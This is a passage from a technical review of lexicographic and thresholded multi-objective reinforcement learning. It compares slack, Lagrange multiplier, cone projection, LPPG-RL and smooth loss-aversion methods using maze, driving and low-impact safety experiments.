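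"Informed targets" came closest to working. For each possible next state, the update uses the charge value of the acceptable action that is best for the lower objective. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the robot beside the charger currently steps onto it. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the threshold. If the tie now goes to waiting, the value of waiting is computed from waiting again at the next step, so it falls to 8.1, then 7.29, then 6.56. This is below 7, so the robot steps onto the charger again, the value of waiting returns to 9, and the cycle repeats.

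A buffer can keep this cycle from affecting behaviour. With a buffer of 1, the update treats waiting as acceptable down to a value of 6, but the robot still requires 7. If each update is small, the value of waiting settles into a narrow range around 6, and the robot steps onto the charger. Tercan and Prabhu caution that the quality of the resulting policy depends on the initial Q-values. They worked out the method only for two objectives, and it doesn't solve the longer maze. They then stopped using Q-values to choose actions and developed a projection algorithm that adjusts the whole policy.

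### A battery as a deadline

Unlike a robot with a real need, the robot in these mazes can wait forever and still collect the full charge. If waiting drains a battery and the state includes the battery level, a single threshold can be enough.

Suppose the robot in the shorter maze starts with 4 units, uses one per step and stops permanently if it runs out before reaching the charger. There is no discounting, and the threshold is 10 everywhere. At the start, the direct route, waiting and the detour all have a charge value of 10, so the robot chooses between them by coins. Waiting would leave 3 units, enough for the direct route but not the detour, so it leads to a loss of 5 coins. The robot therefore takes the detour. When it is beside the charger, it has 1 unit left. Waiting there would use that unit and now has a charge value of 0, so the robot steps onto the charger.

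The same threshold would work in the longer maze. With 14 units, the robot has enough charge for the ten direct steps and two detours. Avoiding both severe rows leaves 8 coins of penalties, while any other pair of detours leaves at least 9. The more charge the robot had, the more tiles it would avoid, without any change to the threshold.

A threshold of 10 requires certainty of reaching the charger, which may be impossible if the robot can be delayed on the way. A threshold of 9.5 allows a 5% risk of never reaching it. But the robot applies the threshold afresh in every state, so it can take a small risk several times, as it did with slack. A designer can reduce the danger by treating the battery as empty while it still holds a couple of units.

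The urban driving paper's success supports the same conclusion. Its agent tries to avoid a collision rather than reach a state of safety, and avoiding a collision is an endpoint objective that is not terminating. A designer can define the energy need in the same way, with a reward of −1 if the battery runs out and 0 otherwise. The robot can then collect coins for as long as it can still get back to a charger. One successful driving agent does not prove that this design works in general, but the design avoids the combination that causes failure in the mazes.

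The driving agent's design also allows handwritten rules in place of learned objectives, because each objective only has to pass on a set of acceptable actions. A robot could use the rule for the distant coin, which requires a reserve plus one unit of energy for every step back to the charger. The robot then needs no Q-value for energy, but the designer has to know the distances.

### Thresholds that change and thresholds as inputs

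Several researchers have tried to set thresholds automatically, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the mazes. Tercan and Prabhu describe a heuristic by Hayes, Howley and Mannion (2020) for groups of agents with several objectives, where the number of thresholds quickly becomes too large to set by hand. The heuristic adjusts the thresholds during training according to the performance the agents have reached so far. As described, the thresholds change over time but not from state to state, so they would not resolve the conflict in the longer maze. A threshold based on past performance may also be too low for a need, because the agent may have achieved less than it requires.

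Tercan and Prabhu suggest using the same idea to add and remove whole constraints during training, but they don't develop it. They also mention work on autonomous driving by Zhang and colleagues (2023), which defines slack using action probabilities instead of Q-values.

*gTLO* makes the threshold an input to the neural network. An ordinary TLQ agent learns a policy for one threshold and must be retrained for another. The generalised agent trains with a new random threshold in each episode and learns how the best action depends on it. After training, a designer could use the same network for a cautious robot by setting a high energy threshold, or for a bolder one by setting a low threshold.

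The network first processes the state and then passes the result to a separate branch for each objective. Each branch receives the thresholds of the objectives ranked above its own. The branch for the top objective receives none, because its Q-values don't depend on any threshold.

The main test used Deep Sea Treasure with images as input. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure, and a weighted sum cannot find most of them. The thresholds for treasure came from 100 evenly spaced values between 0.5 and 100. The table shows averages over ten runs of 250,000 steps.

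| Method | Share of optimal solutions found | Share of its solutions that were optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One network with the threshold as input | 98% | 99% |
| The same method with a separate network for each threshold | 98% | 98% |
| An earlier deep version of TLQ | 66% | 96% |
| Weighted sum | 20% | 100% |

The single network first found all ten solutions after about 61,000 steps on average, while the separate networks needed about 142,000 in total. The separate networks also depended on someone knowing the solutions in advance, because their ten thresholds were set midway between neighbouring treasure values, such as 2.5 for treasures worth 2 and 3.

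In a second test, from manufacturing, the agent controlled the force that holds a steel sheet in place while a press draws it into a cup. It made five decisions per cup and had to balance even wall thickness against low material use while friction varied at random. Separate networks did better early on, but the single network overtook them after about 1,250 cups. Its results also followed the requested thresholds in a more orderly way. The weighted sum again missed the middle of the range.

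These tests don't address the failure in the mazes. The threshold changes between episodes but stays the same in every state within an episode. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent used no discounting and was penalized for every step, and TLQ already worked with that combination. No objective ranks above the top one, so the top objective's Q-values are still calculated as if the agent will head for the best treasure from the next step on. The robot keeps waiting beside its charger because its Q-values are optimistic in the same way.

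*gTLO* limits its method to finite episodes in which the thresholded reward arrives only at the last step. It suggests returning to Geibel's early work to handle thresholded rewards that arrive earlier. A network that takes the threshold as an input could also help, because the agent could lower the threshold by the amount of that reward it has already received. Training would have to include episodes in which the threshold changes partway through.

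## Algorithms that keep the order: slack, strict priority and gradient projection

A robot can wait beside its charger forever only if its algorithm lets it accept less charge than it could get. One remedy is to allow almost no loss of charge, which comes close to a strict order. Another is to adjust the whole policy instead of comparing Q-values in each state.

### From a total slack to a slack per step

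Wray and colleagues define slack as a limit on the total loss of return. An agent that chooses one action at a time has to divide this total among its steps. Giving up δ at every step can reduce the total return by δ ÷ (1 − γ), so a total slack of D allows a loss of D × (1 − γ) per step.

This makes the agent very cautious. In the shorter maze, with a charge of 10 and γ = 0.9, the detour around the bad tile lowers the charge return from 9 to 7.29, a loss of 1.71. A designer who allows a total loss of 2 would accept that, but the allowance per step is then only 0.2, and the robot loses the whole 1.71 in the step where it turns off the direct route. The rule therefore forbids the detour, because the allowance per step is set low enough to keep the total loss within 2 even if the robot makes the same concession at every step.

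Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray and colleagues proved that their planning algorithm finds the desired policy if the slacks are small enough, but that such slacks are generally too small to accommodate the user's preferences. Pineda and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2015 and argued that an agent can ignore the bounds on slack and still be useful in practice, although it loses the guarantee.

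### A driving agent with slack

The agent in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses slack in this looser way. Cutting values inside the update causes errors, and the paper argues that it is also unnecessary, because the cut only serves to make several actions count as good enough, which the agent can do when it chooses an action. The agent therefore learns uncut Q-values and accepts every action whose Q-value is within a slack of the best action's in the same state.

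The agent drives through a simulated four-way intersection with up to 32 other vehicles in view. It has four objectives, in this order:

- ruling out impossible lane changes, by a handwritten rule;
- avoiding collisions, which it learns;
- yielding and turning from the correct lane, which it also learns;
- driving fast and comfortably, by a handwritten rule.

The table shows how often three agents broke the rules in 1,000 test episodes. The last agent learned a separate Q-value for each nearby vehicle and acted on the lowest.

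| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives, one Q-value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The last agent also reached a good policy in 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the simpler ranked agent. It collided in 3.5% of episodes on a ring road it had not trained on.

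Ranking may not explain the whole improvement over the weighted sum. The ranked agents also had handwritten rules and a separate network for traffic rules, while the weighted agent learned everything from one reward. Changing the weights did not improve the weighted agent significantly, though the paper says that a good set may exist.

The researchers set the slack for collisions to 0.2 during training, then tuned it by hand before testing. Since a collision scores −1, a slack of 0.2 can allow an action that adds about 20 percentage points to the risk of an imminent crash. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee would permit a total loss of 20, so it would provide no protection.

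### Almost no slack

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use slack only to allow for estimation errors. Their value-based algorithm keeps one Q-value per objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose Q-values for the first objective are within a small tolerance δ of the best, then filters those by the second objective in the same way, and so on. As in TLQ, the Q-learning update considers only actions that remain after filtering by the higher-priority objectives, but it does not cut values off at a threshold.

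Suppose a robot has these options:

| Action | True energy value | Current estimate | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old charger | 9 | 9.001 | 2 |
| New charger | 9 | 8.998 | 6 |
| Mine | 8.9 | 8.9 | 40 |

With no tolerance, the robot picks the old charger because of noise in its estimates. With a tolerance of 0.05, it keeps both chargers as options and picks the new one for its coins. With a tolerance of 0.2, the mine also remains an option, and the robot gives up energy for coins.

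Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- all rewards are bounded;
- every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace;
- the tolerance is above zero but smaller than the gap between the true Q-values of any two actions, for every objective in every state.

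The last condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero gap, which is 0.1 for energy in the table. Taken literally, it would exclude exact ties, and without ties the lower objectives would never affect the choice of action.

The proof takes the objectives one at a time, as Gabor and colleagues did, but the tolerance fixes the step that looked weak in their argument. Once the estimates for an objective are accurate enough, the tolerance keeps every tied action and excludes every worse one. It can still fail to do this if it shrinks to zero faster than the estimates converge.

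A designer usually can't check the last condition, because it depends on the Q-values the agent is trying to learn. For any other tolerance, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in the limit, the first two objectives each fall at most δ ÷ (1 − γ) below their values under a lexicographically optimal policy. The third objective has no such bound. If energy and coolant rank above coins, the robot may accept an action that is slightly worse for energy and better for coolant but brings no coins.

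Convergence to the strict order also has a drawback. At the start of the shorter maze, the direct route, waiting and the detour have charge values of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The tolerance must be below 0.81, so only the direct route passes. The robot never waits, but it crosses the bad tile and loses 5 coins to reach its charger two steps sooner. A robot that needs 6 units and can get either 9 or 8.9 must take the 9, however many coins it loses by doing so. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the small tolerance avoids the problems of slack only by limiting the method to a strict order.

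### Lagrange multipliers

Skalse and colleagues' second algorithm is a policy-gradient method. The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the method repeatedly moves them along the gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

Write J₁ for the expected energy return and J₂ for the expected return in coins. Suppose training for energy alone has levelled off at J₁ = k. The algorithm then has to solve

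maximise J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ k − δ.

It replaces the constraint with a term in the objective and maximises

J₂ + λ(J₁ − k + δ),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. After each step, λ rises in proportion to how far J₁ is below k − δ, and falls when J₁ is above it, though never below zero.

Suppose k is 9, δ is 0.1, and pursuing coins has lowered the energy return to 8.5. This is 0.4 below the limit of 8.9, so λ keeps rising until the policy gives energy enough weight to bring the return back above 8.9. λ rises this way even if the robot needs an energy return of only 6.

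Training the objectives one after another would be slow, so the algorithm trains them together at different speeds. Let β₁ and β₂ be the learning rates for energy and coins, with β₂ shrinking faster. Each update then follows the gradient of

(β₁ + λβ₂)J₁ + β₂J₂.

With β₁ = 0.01, β₂ = 0.001 and λ = 20, the weights are 0.03 for energy and 0.001 for coins, so energy counts 30 times as much as coins. If λ rises to 50, energy counts 60 times as much as coins. The algorithm uses a weighted sum at every moment, but the designer doesn't have to choose the weights.

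Skalse and colleagues prove that if the underlying single-reward algorithm finds a local or global optimum, up to some error, this method finds a local or global lexicographic optimum, also up to some error. They work this out for two standard algorithms. The version based on A2C, called LA2C, reaches a local optimum. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the estimates of the returns are linear, and that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. A robot that stops for good when its battery runs out violates the last assumption, unless the episode restarts.

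LPPO, the version based on PPO, reaches a global optimum if two-layer neural networks represent both the policy and the Q-values and several technical conditions hold. The remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide.

A local optimum can meet a need poorly. A robot may settle at a slow charger because every small change to its policy brings less energy. The algorithm then protects that energy level while it maximises coins, even though there may be a better charger across the room.

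### Comparison with constrained methods

In one experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random problems with four actions and either 256 or 512 states, and varied the number of rewards. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

In another experiment, they compared their algorithms with three constrained methods. RCPO limits the expected cost, VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set amount, and AproPO keeps both reward and cost within bounds. The ranked algorithms minimised cost first and then maximised reward. They included LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, which is a neural-network version of the value-based algorithm. Each algorithm ran ten times in each environment.

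| Environment | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: raise a pole while the cart stays in a safe region | All quite safe except VaR_AC | LDQN highest, then RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO |
| GridNav: reach a goal without entering unsafe squares | LDQN safest, AproPO poor, the rest similar | LA2C and LPPO highest, VaR_AC fairly high, RCPO and AproPO low, LDQN none |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | All about as bad as a random agent | LA2C and RCPO highest |

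LDQN never reached the goal in GridNav, which suggests how a strict order can go wrong. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction, so any route near an unsafe square carries some risk. An agent that puts avoiding risk strictly first therefore has reason to stay away. The order alone doesn't explain the failure, though, because LA2C and LPPO did better with the same ranking.

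Skalse and colleagues say the algorithms failed gracefully at the intersection, because they still improved the second objective when the first was too difficult. That seems less reassuring when the first objective is a need, since a robot that can't learn to recharge would collect coins until its battery ran out.

A constrained method needs a limit set in advance, whereas a ranked one looks for the safest policy available. Skalse and colleagues see this as an advantage of ranking when nobody knows how much safety is attainable. But their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning, and they have no input for a known requirement, such as the amount of energy a robot needs, which its designer often knows.

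### Projecting a gradient onto a cone

Tercan and Prabhu's policy-gradient method uses thresholds and adjusts a lower objective's gradient so that following the gradient doesn't harm higher objectives. An earlier method by Uchibe and Doya removes the part of the gradient that points against a higher objective. If no acceptable direction remains, it drops the most violated constraint, even if that constraint matters most.

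Removing the opposing part leaves a direction along which the higher objective is momentarily level. But a learning step has a finite length, and a straight step along the contour of a rounded hill ends slightly lower down. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the direction to point a little uphill. Let a be the gradient of the higher objective and g the gradient of the lower one. The acceptable directions form a cone around a, which contains every vector x that satisfies

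(a · x) ÷ (|a| |x|) ≥ sin Δ.

The angle Δ sets how cautious the method is. At Δ = 0, the cone is the whole half of the space that doesn't point against a. If g lies outside the cone, the method replaces it with the nearest vector inside:

gᵖ = (cos Δ ÷ sin φ) × sin(Δ + φ) × [ g + a × (|g| ÷ |a|) × (sin φ tan Δ − cos φ) ],

where φ is the angle between a and g.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, the energy gradient is (1, 0) and the coin gradient is (−3, 4). Following the coin gradient would reduce energy. With Δ = 0, the projection is (0, 4), which leaves energy unchanged. With Δ = 10°, it is about (0.59, 3.37), so the robot gains a little energy but makes less progress on coins.

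After each episode, the algorithm finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, or the last objective if all the others have reached theirs. It projects that objective's gradient onto the cone of each higher-ranked objective in turn. If the result lies in all the cones, the algorithm updates the policy in that direction. Otherwise, it finds no acceptable direction.

As described so far, the method protects any surplus as well as the threshold. A robot with an energy return of 9 and a threshold of 6 could not give up any energy for coins. Tercan and Prabhu add an option that ignores an objective's cone when its return exceeds the threshold by more than a chosen buffer. The robot can then trade surplus energy for coins, as TLO is meant to allow, and the cone applies again once the energy return falls to within the buffer above 6.

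The method avoids TLQ's failures in the mazes because it compares the threshold with the return of a whole episode, not with a Q-value in each state. A robot that waits beside the charger for the whole episode receives no charge, so its return falls below the threshold and it learns to step forward. The return also includes rewards from earlier in the episode, but the policy is Markov. To forage only after a bad morning, the forager would still need a record of how its morning went.

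Tercan and Prabhu prove that small steps raise the current objective without lowering any higher-priority one, until no sufficiently safe direction remains. The proof assumes concave objectives, which are shaped like a single rounded hill, but the returns of a neural-network policy generally aren't concave.

They tested the method on two maze tasks, with ten runs each:

| First objective | Second objective | Runs that found a policy with 90% success |
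|---|---|---|
| Avoid penalties from bad tiles | Finish quickly | 7 of 10 |
| Reach the goal | Avoid bad tiles | 4 of 10 |

These results improve on TLQ, which fails on both kinds of task. But most runs failed on the second task, the one that resembles reaching a charger. The agent could avoid every bad tile in that task, so the test didn't require it to cross mild tiles to get around severe ones. Tercan and Prabhu used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm with noisy gradients, and expect more stable algorithms to do better.

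They also tested the method on the search for one fruit among 32, where TLQ had failed. The method found the right fruit with a suitable Δ but failed with Δ = 0.

### Projection without thresholds

Qiu and colleagues criticize both cone projection and the Lagrange method for using thresholds tied to the reward scale. If a designer switches from measuring energy in kilowatt-hours to watt-hours, every threshold must change by a factor of 1,000. Their method, LPPG-RL, has no thresholds by default. It looks for the direction closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient without pointing against the gradient of any higher-priority objective.

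Removing the opposing parts one at a time may not produce this direction, because correcting for coolant can create a new conflict with energy. LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's algorithm, which keeps track of its earlier corrections as it cycles through the objectives until it reaches the closest acceptable direction. With three objectives this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 for the fastest of three general-purpose solvers. With about 100 objectives the speed advantage disappeared.

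At each update, the method also draws a random number N and considers only the top N objectives. With three objectives, a third of the updates use only the first, a third use the first two, and a third use all three. Qiu and colleagues introduced this to prevent the lowest-priority objective from determining where the agent explores.

They tested the method on a map where an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps. An obstacle return of 0 means no collision.

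| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lagrange multipliers (LPPO) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues explain that the two older methods satisfied the obstacle objective early in training, then optimized mainly for the goal and got stuck on a route through the obstacle. The same could happen to a robot that starts with a full battery, because it meets its energy threshold before it has learned to charge.

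When Qiu and colleagues added a second goal with lower priority, the full method again completed every task. Without the random N, the agent earned a return of 604 on the second goal but only 199 on the first. Cone projection now avoided the obstacle and reached the first goal but usually not the second. Its results depend on thresholds that Qiu and colleagues had to choose, so it might have done better with different ones.

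A strict comparison would rank LPPG-RL last in the table, because it scores 98 on the first objective and the others score 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration noise and count the boundary objective as complete. That is sensible, but accepting 98 as good enough amounts to applying a threshold.

Their test on a simulated humanoid raises the same question. Staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving energy third. Over five runs, the averages were:

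| Method | Upright | Forward | Energy cost (lower is better) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with default weights | 571 | 62 | 27 | 620 |
| LPPG-RL | 543 | 108 | 16 | 624 |

LPPG-RL did better on the two lower objectives and slightly worse on the top one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the random N, which leaves only part of the training for staying upright. The difference on the top objective is within the variation between runs, but the experiment gives no evidence that the method protects the first priority better than a weighted sum.

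The convergence theorem is also weak because its limit on the step size can be zero. The step can be at most 2(gᵢ · d) ÷ (Lᵢ|d|²) for every objective i, where d is the chosen direction and Lᵢ measures how quickly the gradient changes. When two objectives conflict, the closest acceptable direction is exactly neutral for one of the higher ones, so gᵢ · d = 0 and the largest permitted step is zero. Cone projection avoids this when Δ is above zero, because its direction always slightly improves the higher objectives.

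### A single weight and a set of teachers

The Lagrange method produces weights as it learns, and *Safety embedding*, a 2025 work-in-progress paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, proposes reusing them. They train an agent with LPPO, then use the weights from the last training step to combine safety and task into a single reward. Any ordinary agent can then learn from that reward. Earlier methods searched for suitable weights by training agents repeatedly, and in one of them this search took about 86% of the total computation.

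The fixed weights have the same limits as any weighted sum, and it is unclear which weights are right. In the proof by Skalse and colleagues, the learning rate for the task shrinks faster than the one for safety, so the ratio of the weights grows without limit. If an implementation follows that schedule, the result depends on when training stops. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues run LPPO several times to check whether it reaches similar weights, and they do a preliminary test of whether the weights also work on other roads. The driving simulator they use has no randomness and deducts 2,000 points for crashing or leaving the road.

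Convergence proofs don't show how well an agent meets its needs while it is still learning, and a robot can run out of energy long before its policy converges. A regret guarantee would address this by bounding the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, cite a 2025 paper by Xue and colleagues for regret guarantees in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

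Jang and colleagues apply ranking to language models that solve math problems. They rank correct answers first, then sound reasoning, then brevity. They train specialist models for these objectives and use them as teachers for one student model. After the student writes a solution, the method checks the objectives in order, and the specialist for the first objective on which the solution falls short corrects the student. If the solution meets every objective, the student receives no correction.

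A specialist in brevity may still push the student towards mistakes. The method therefore represents each specialist's correction as a change in the probabilities of the next word or word fragment, and removes any part that opposes a higher-ranked specialist. This applies the idea of gradient projection to the model's output instead of its parameters.

The student had about 30 billion parameters. With two specialists, it kept all the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in brevity. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Jang and colleagues call their method a heuristic and don't claim that it guarantees the final policy will respect the order.

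Its test for correctness works like a threshold, because a correct answer can't become more correct, whereas brevity has no such limit. A solution falls short if it scores below the average of the student's other attempts at the same problem, so the standard rises as the student improves.

### Which methods suit needs

The methods differ in when they let a lower objective influence the choice:

| Method | A higher objective gives way when it is | What the proofs cover |
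|---|---|---|
| Slack in each state | Within a chosen amount of the best available | A limit on the total loss |
| Value-based algorithm with a small tolerance | Almost exactly at its best | Convergence to the strict order |
| Lagrange multipliers | Almost exactly at the best level reached so far | Convergence, in some cases only to a local optimum |
| Cone projection that ignores surpluses | Above its threshold | Steady improvement, for concave objectives |
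| LPPG-RL | Not harmed by the next step | Convergence, with a limit on step size |
| Ranked teachers | At its maximum score, or above average | Nothing about the final policy |

Cone projection is the only one of these reinforcement-learning methods that accepts a true threshold, such as 6 units of energy, and lets the agent use whatever lies above it. In principle this makes it the best suited to needs, but it has the weakest experimental record on the task of reaching a goal. The Lagrange method could accept a threshold if it were changed slightly to require an energy return of at least 6 or the best level reached, whichever is lower, but the proofs by Skalse and colleagues don't cover this version.

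A designer can also keep the strict order and put a penalty for letting energy fall below 6 at the top, as in the world with food, drink and gold. All policies that avoid the penalty tie at 0, so the agent chooses among them by the coins they collect. The value-based algorithm still converges if the state includes the energy level and the other conditions hold.

Chance can break these ties, because even a slightly lower expected penalty ranks higher under the strict order. A larger tolerance restores the ties, but at γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 in each state lets the total discounted shortfall exceed its minimum by up to 2.

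## When the needs cannot all be met: ranking compared with smooth aggregation

The robots in the mazes could have met their needs with a better algorithm, but no algorithm can meet every need when there isn't enough time or food.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours a day, and each hour yields one unit of food, water or work. It ranks food first, water second and work last, with a threshold of 6 units for each need. Under TLO, it spends 6 hours on food, which meets the first threshold, and the remaining 4 on water, leaving none for work.

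If a level below 5 is fatal, this agent dies of thirst. It could have survived by spending 5 hours on each need, but TLO ranks that plan lower because 5 units of food is below the threshold.

| Hours | Food threshold | Water threshold | Food | Water | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the second row, the designer has set the food threshold at 11, perhaps out of caution. The agent can't gather that much in a day, so it gathers food for all 10 hours and gets no water. With 14 hours and the original thresholds, the ranking works well, because the agent meets both needs and has 2 hours left for work.

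Ranking can also be right when time is short. If food below 6 were fatal and low water only slowed the agent down, 6 food and 4 water would be better than 5 of each. In the first row, TLO fails because it ranks one need above the other even though both are equally vital.

### Thresholds out of reach

A food threshold of 11 is easy to recognise as too high, but the same mistake is harder to see when the need is a probability of survival, because the agent can almost always do something to make itself slightly safer.

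Suppose an agent faces an 8% risk of dying each day, and each hour it spends on precautions halves the remaining risk. The agent ranks survival above work and divides its 10 hours between precautions and work in whole hours.

| Survival threshold | Hours of precautions | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0 |
| 99.999% | 10, threshold not reached | 0 |

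The tenth hour of precautions lowers the risk by about 1 in 12,800. Below the threshold, even a gain that small outranks any amount of work. The agent would need 13 hours to reach 99.999%, so it would never do any work.

Small daily risks add up, however. An agent that survives each day with a probability of 99% has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, so a designer has good reason to set a high threshold. But the designer needs to know what level the agent can reach, because a threshold even slightly above that level stops the agent from working on its task at all.

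### Stuck with two bottles

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave agents a task and a safety objective of leaving their surroundings undisturbed. The safety reward depends on how far the surroundings are from their original state, so the agent loses a point when it disturbs something and regains it when it puts things right. Models of drive similarly reward an animal for moving back towards its set point. They tested several rules for choosing actions, all based on lexicographic ordering.

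According to Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, agents with a threshold on safety could balance the two objectives well, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the threshold was too high.

One of the test environments, BreakableBottles, shows how this can happen. An agent has to carry two bottles along a row of five tiles. If it carries both at once, then on each of the three middle tiles it has a 10% chance of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. It never drops a bottle if it carries them one at a time.

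While still exploring, the agent sometimes picks up both bottles. It can't put one back, and if it walks straight to the destination, it has a 27% chance of dropping at least one. Standing still breaks nothing, so when the risk of walking exceeds what the threshold allows, TLO ranks standing still first, even though each step of delay reduces the agent's task reward.

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that in some runs the thresholded agent's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and did not catch up until around episode 4,000. As the agent explored less, it stopped picking up both bottles and no longer got stuck.

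A need that runs down over time would make it harder for the agent to get stuck permanently, because standing still would also bring it closer to death. The agent could still waste most of its energy before it moved.

### A smooth function in place of the threshold

Smith and colleagues replace the threshold with a function that penalises large shortfalls much more heavily than small ones. The agent applies the function f to its value X for each objective and adds up the results:

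f(X) = ln(X + 1) if X is above 0,

f(X) = 1 − e^(−X) otherwise.

The function is called SFELLA, for split-function exp-log loss aversion. A need that is 1 unit below its threshold lowers the score by 1.72 points, one that is 2 units below lowers it by 6.39, and one that is 3 units below lowers it by 19.09. Gains raise the score slowly. Three units of task reward add 1.39 points, and 30 units add 3.43.

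For the agent with 10 hours and two thresholds of 6, TLO's plan has shortfalls of 0 and 2, for a penalty of 6.39 points. The even split has two shortfalls of 1, for a total penalty of 3.44. The smooth agent chooses the even split and survives. Smith and colleagues point out that a smooth function of this kind gives priority to whichever objective has fallen furthest, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which one comes first.

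With 14 hours, the smooth agent also spends 6 on food, 6 on water and 2 on work, provided that food and water above the threshold earn nothing. If surplus food and water also earned reward through the logarithm, the agent would divide the last 2 hours equally among food, water and work, and would work for only 40 minutes.

The smooth function only partly compensates for a badly chosen threshold. With a food threshold of 11 and a water threshold of 6, the agent equalises the two shortfalls and ends with 7.5 units of food and 2.5 of water. That is better balanced than 10 units of food and no water, but the agent still dies.

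The penalty also depends on when the agent applies the function. Suppose one agent is 2 units short today and fully fed tomorrow, while another is 1 unit short on both days. If they add up the two days first, each has a total of −2 and a penalty of 6.39. If they apply the function to each day separately and then add the results, the first agent's penalty is still 6.39, but the second's is 3.44. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert wrote *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, and one of them notes in its discussion that transforming each reward separately is more risk-averse but slows learning. Their experiments apply the function to Q-values, so a later gain can cancel an earlier loss.

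### How the two agents scored

Smith and colleagues compared the agents in four environments from Vamplew and colleagues' 2021 paper. In UnbreakableBottles, the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped. In Doors, the quickest route to the goal leaves doors open, and the best route takes two more steps to close them. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.

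Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, ran it for another 100, and repeated this 100 times. They judged performance by a score hidden from the agents. It deducts points for lasting damage, such as 50 for every bottle left on the ground.

| Environment | Smooth, in training | Thresholded, in training | Weighted sum, in training | Smooth, afterwards | Thresholded, afterwards | Weighted sum, afterwards |
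|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

The smooth agent did better than the thresholded one during training in three of the four environments, though by a wide margin only in BreakableBottles. After training, the two were practically equal in those three. The difference matters mainly for an agent that has to learn in the real world, where mistakes made during training have consequences.

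In Sokoban, the thresholded agent did far better than the smooth one and always learned to keep the box out of the corner. The smooth agent's final average of 4.36 is what we would expect if 19 of its 100 runs ended with the careful route, worth 40, and 81 ended with the box in the corner, worth −4. Smith and colleagues suggest that in Sokoban it may be especially important to get safety right before pursuing the task, which is the order a ranking imposes.

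When they multiplied the safety reward by 10, the smooth agent also reached 40, so its earlier failure came from the scale of the rewards. They had designed the function for values between about −3 and 3, but the task rewards in these environments were much larger. A designer who uses a smooth function therefore still has to choose how large each objective's numbers should be.

Smith and colleagues expected the smooth agent to have its greatest advantage when the scale of the rewards changed. They multiplied either the safety reward or the task reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 in each environment, which gave 32 variants. According to their results table, the smooth agent did significantly better than the thresholded one during training in 16 variants and significantly worse in 7. (The table shows six wins for the smooth agent among the variants with a changed safety reward, but the paper's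 text gives five.) They consider the support for their prediction mixed at best.

Which agent scored higher also depended on the environment. With a tenth of the original safety reward, the smooth agent closed the doors and scored 43, while the thresholded agent left them open and scored 25. With the same change in BreakableBottles, the smooth agent scored 16.0 and the thresholded agent scored 27.6. A fixed threshold presumably stops working when the penalties become too small to cross it. A smooth function has a similar weakness because it penalises small numbers only lightly.

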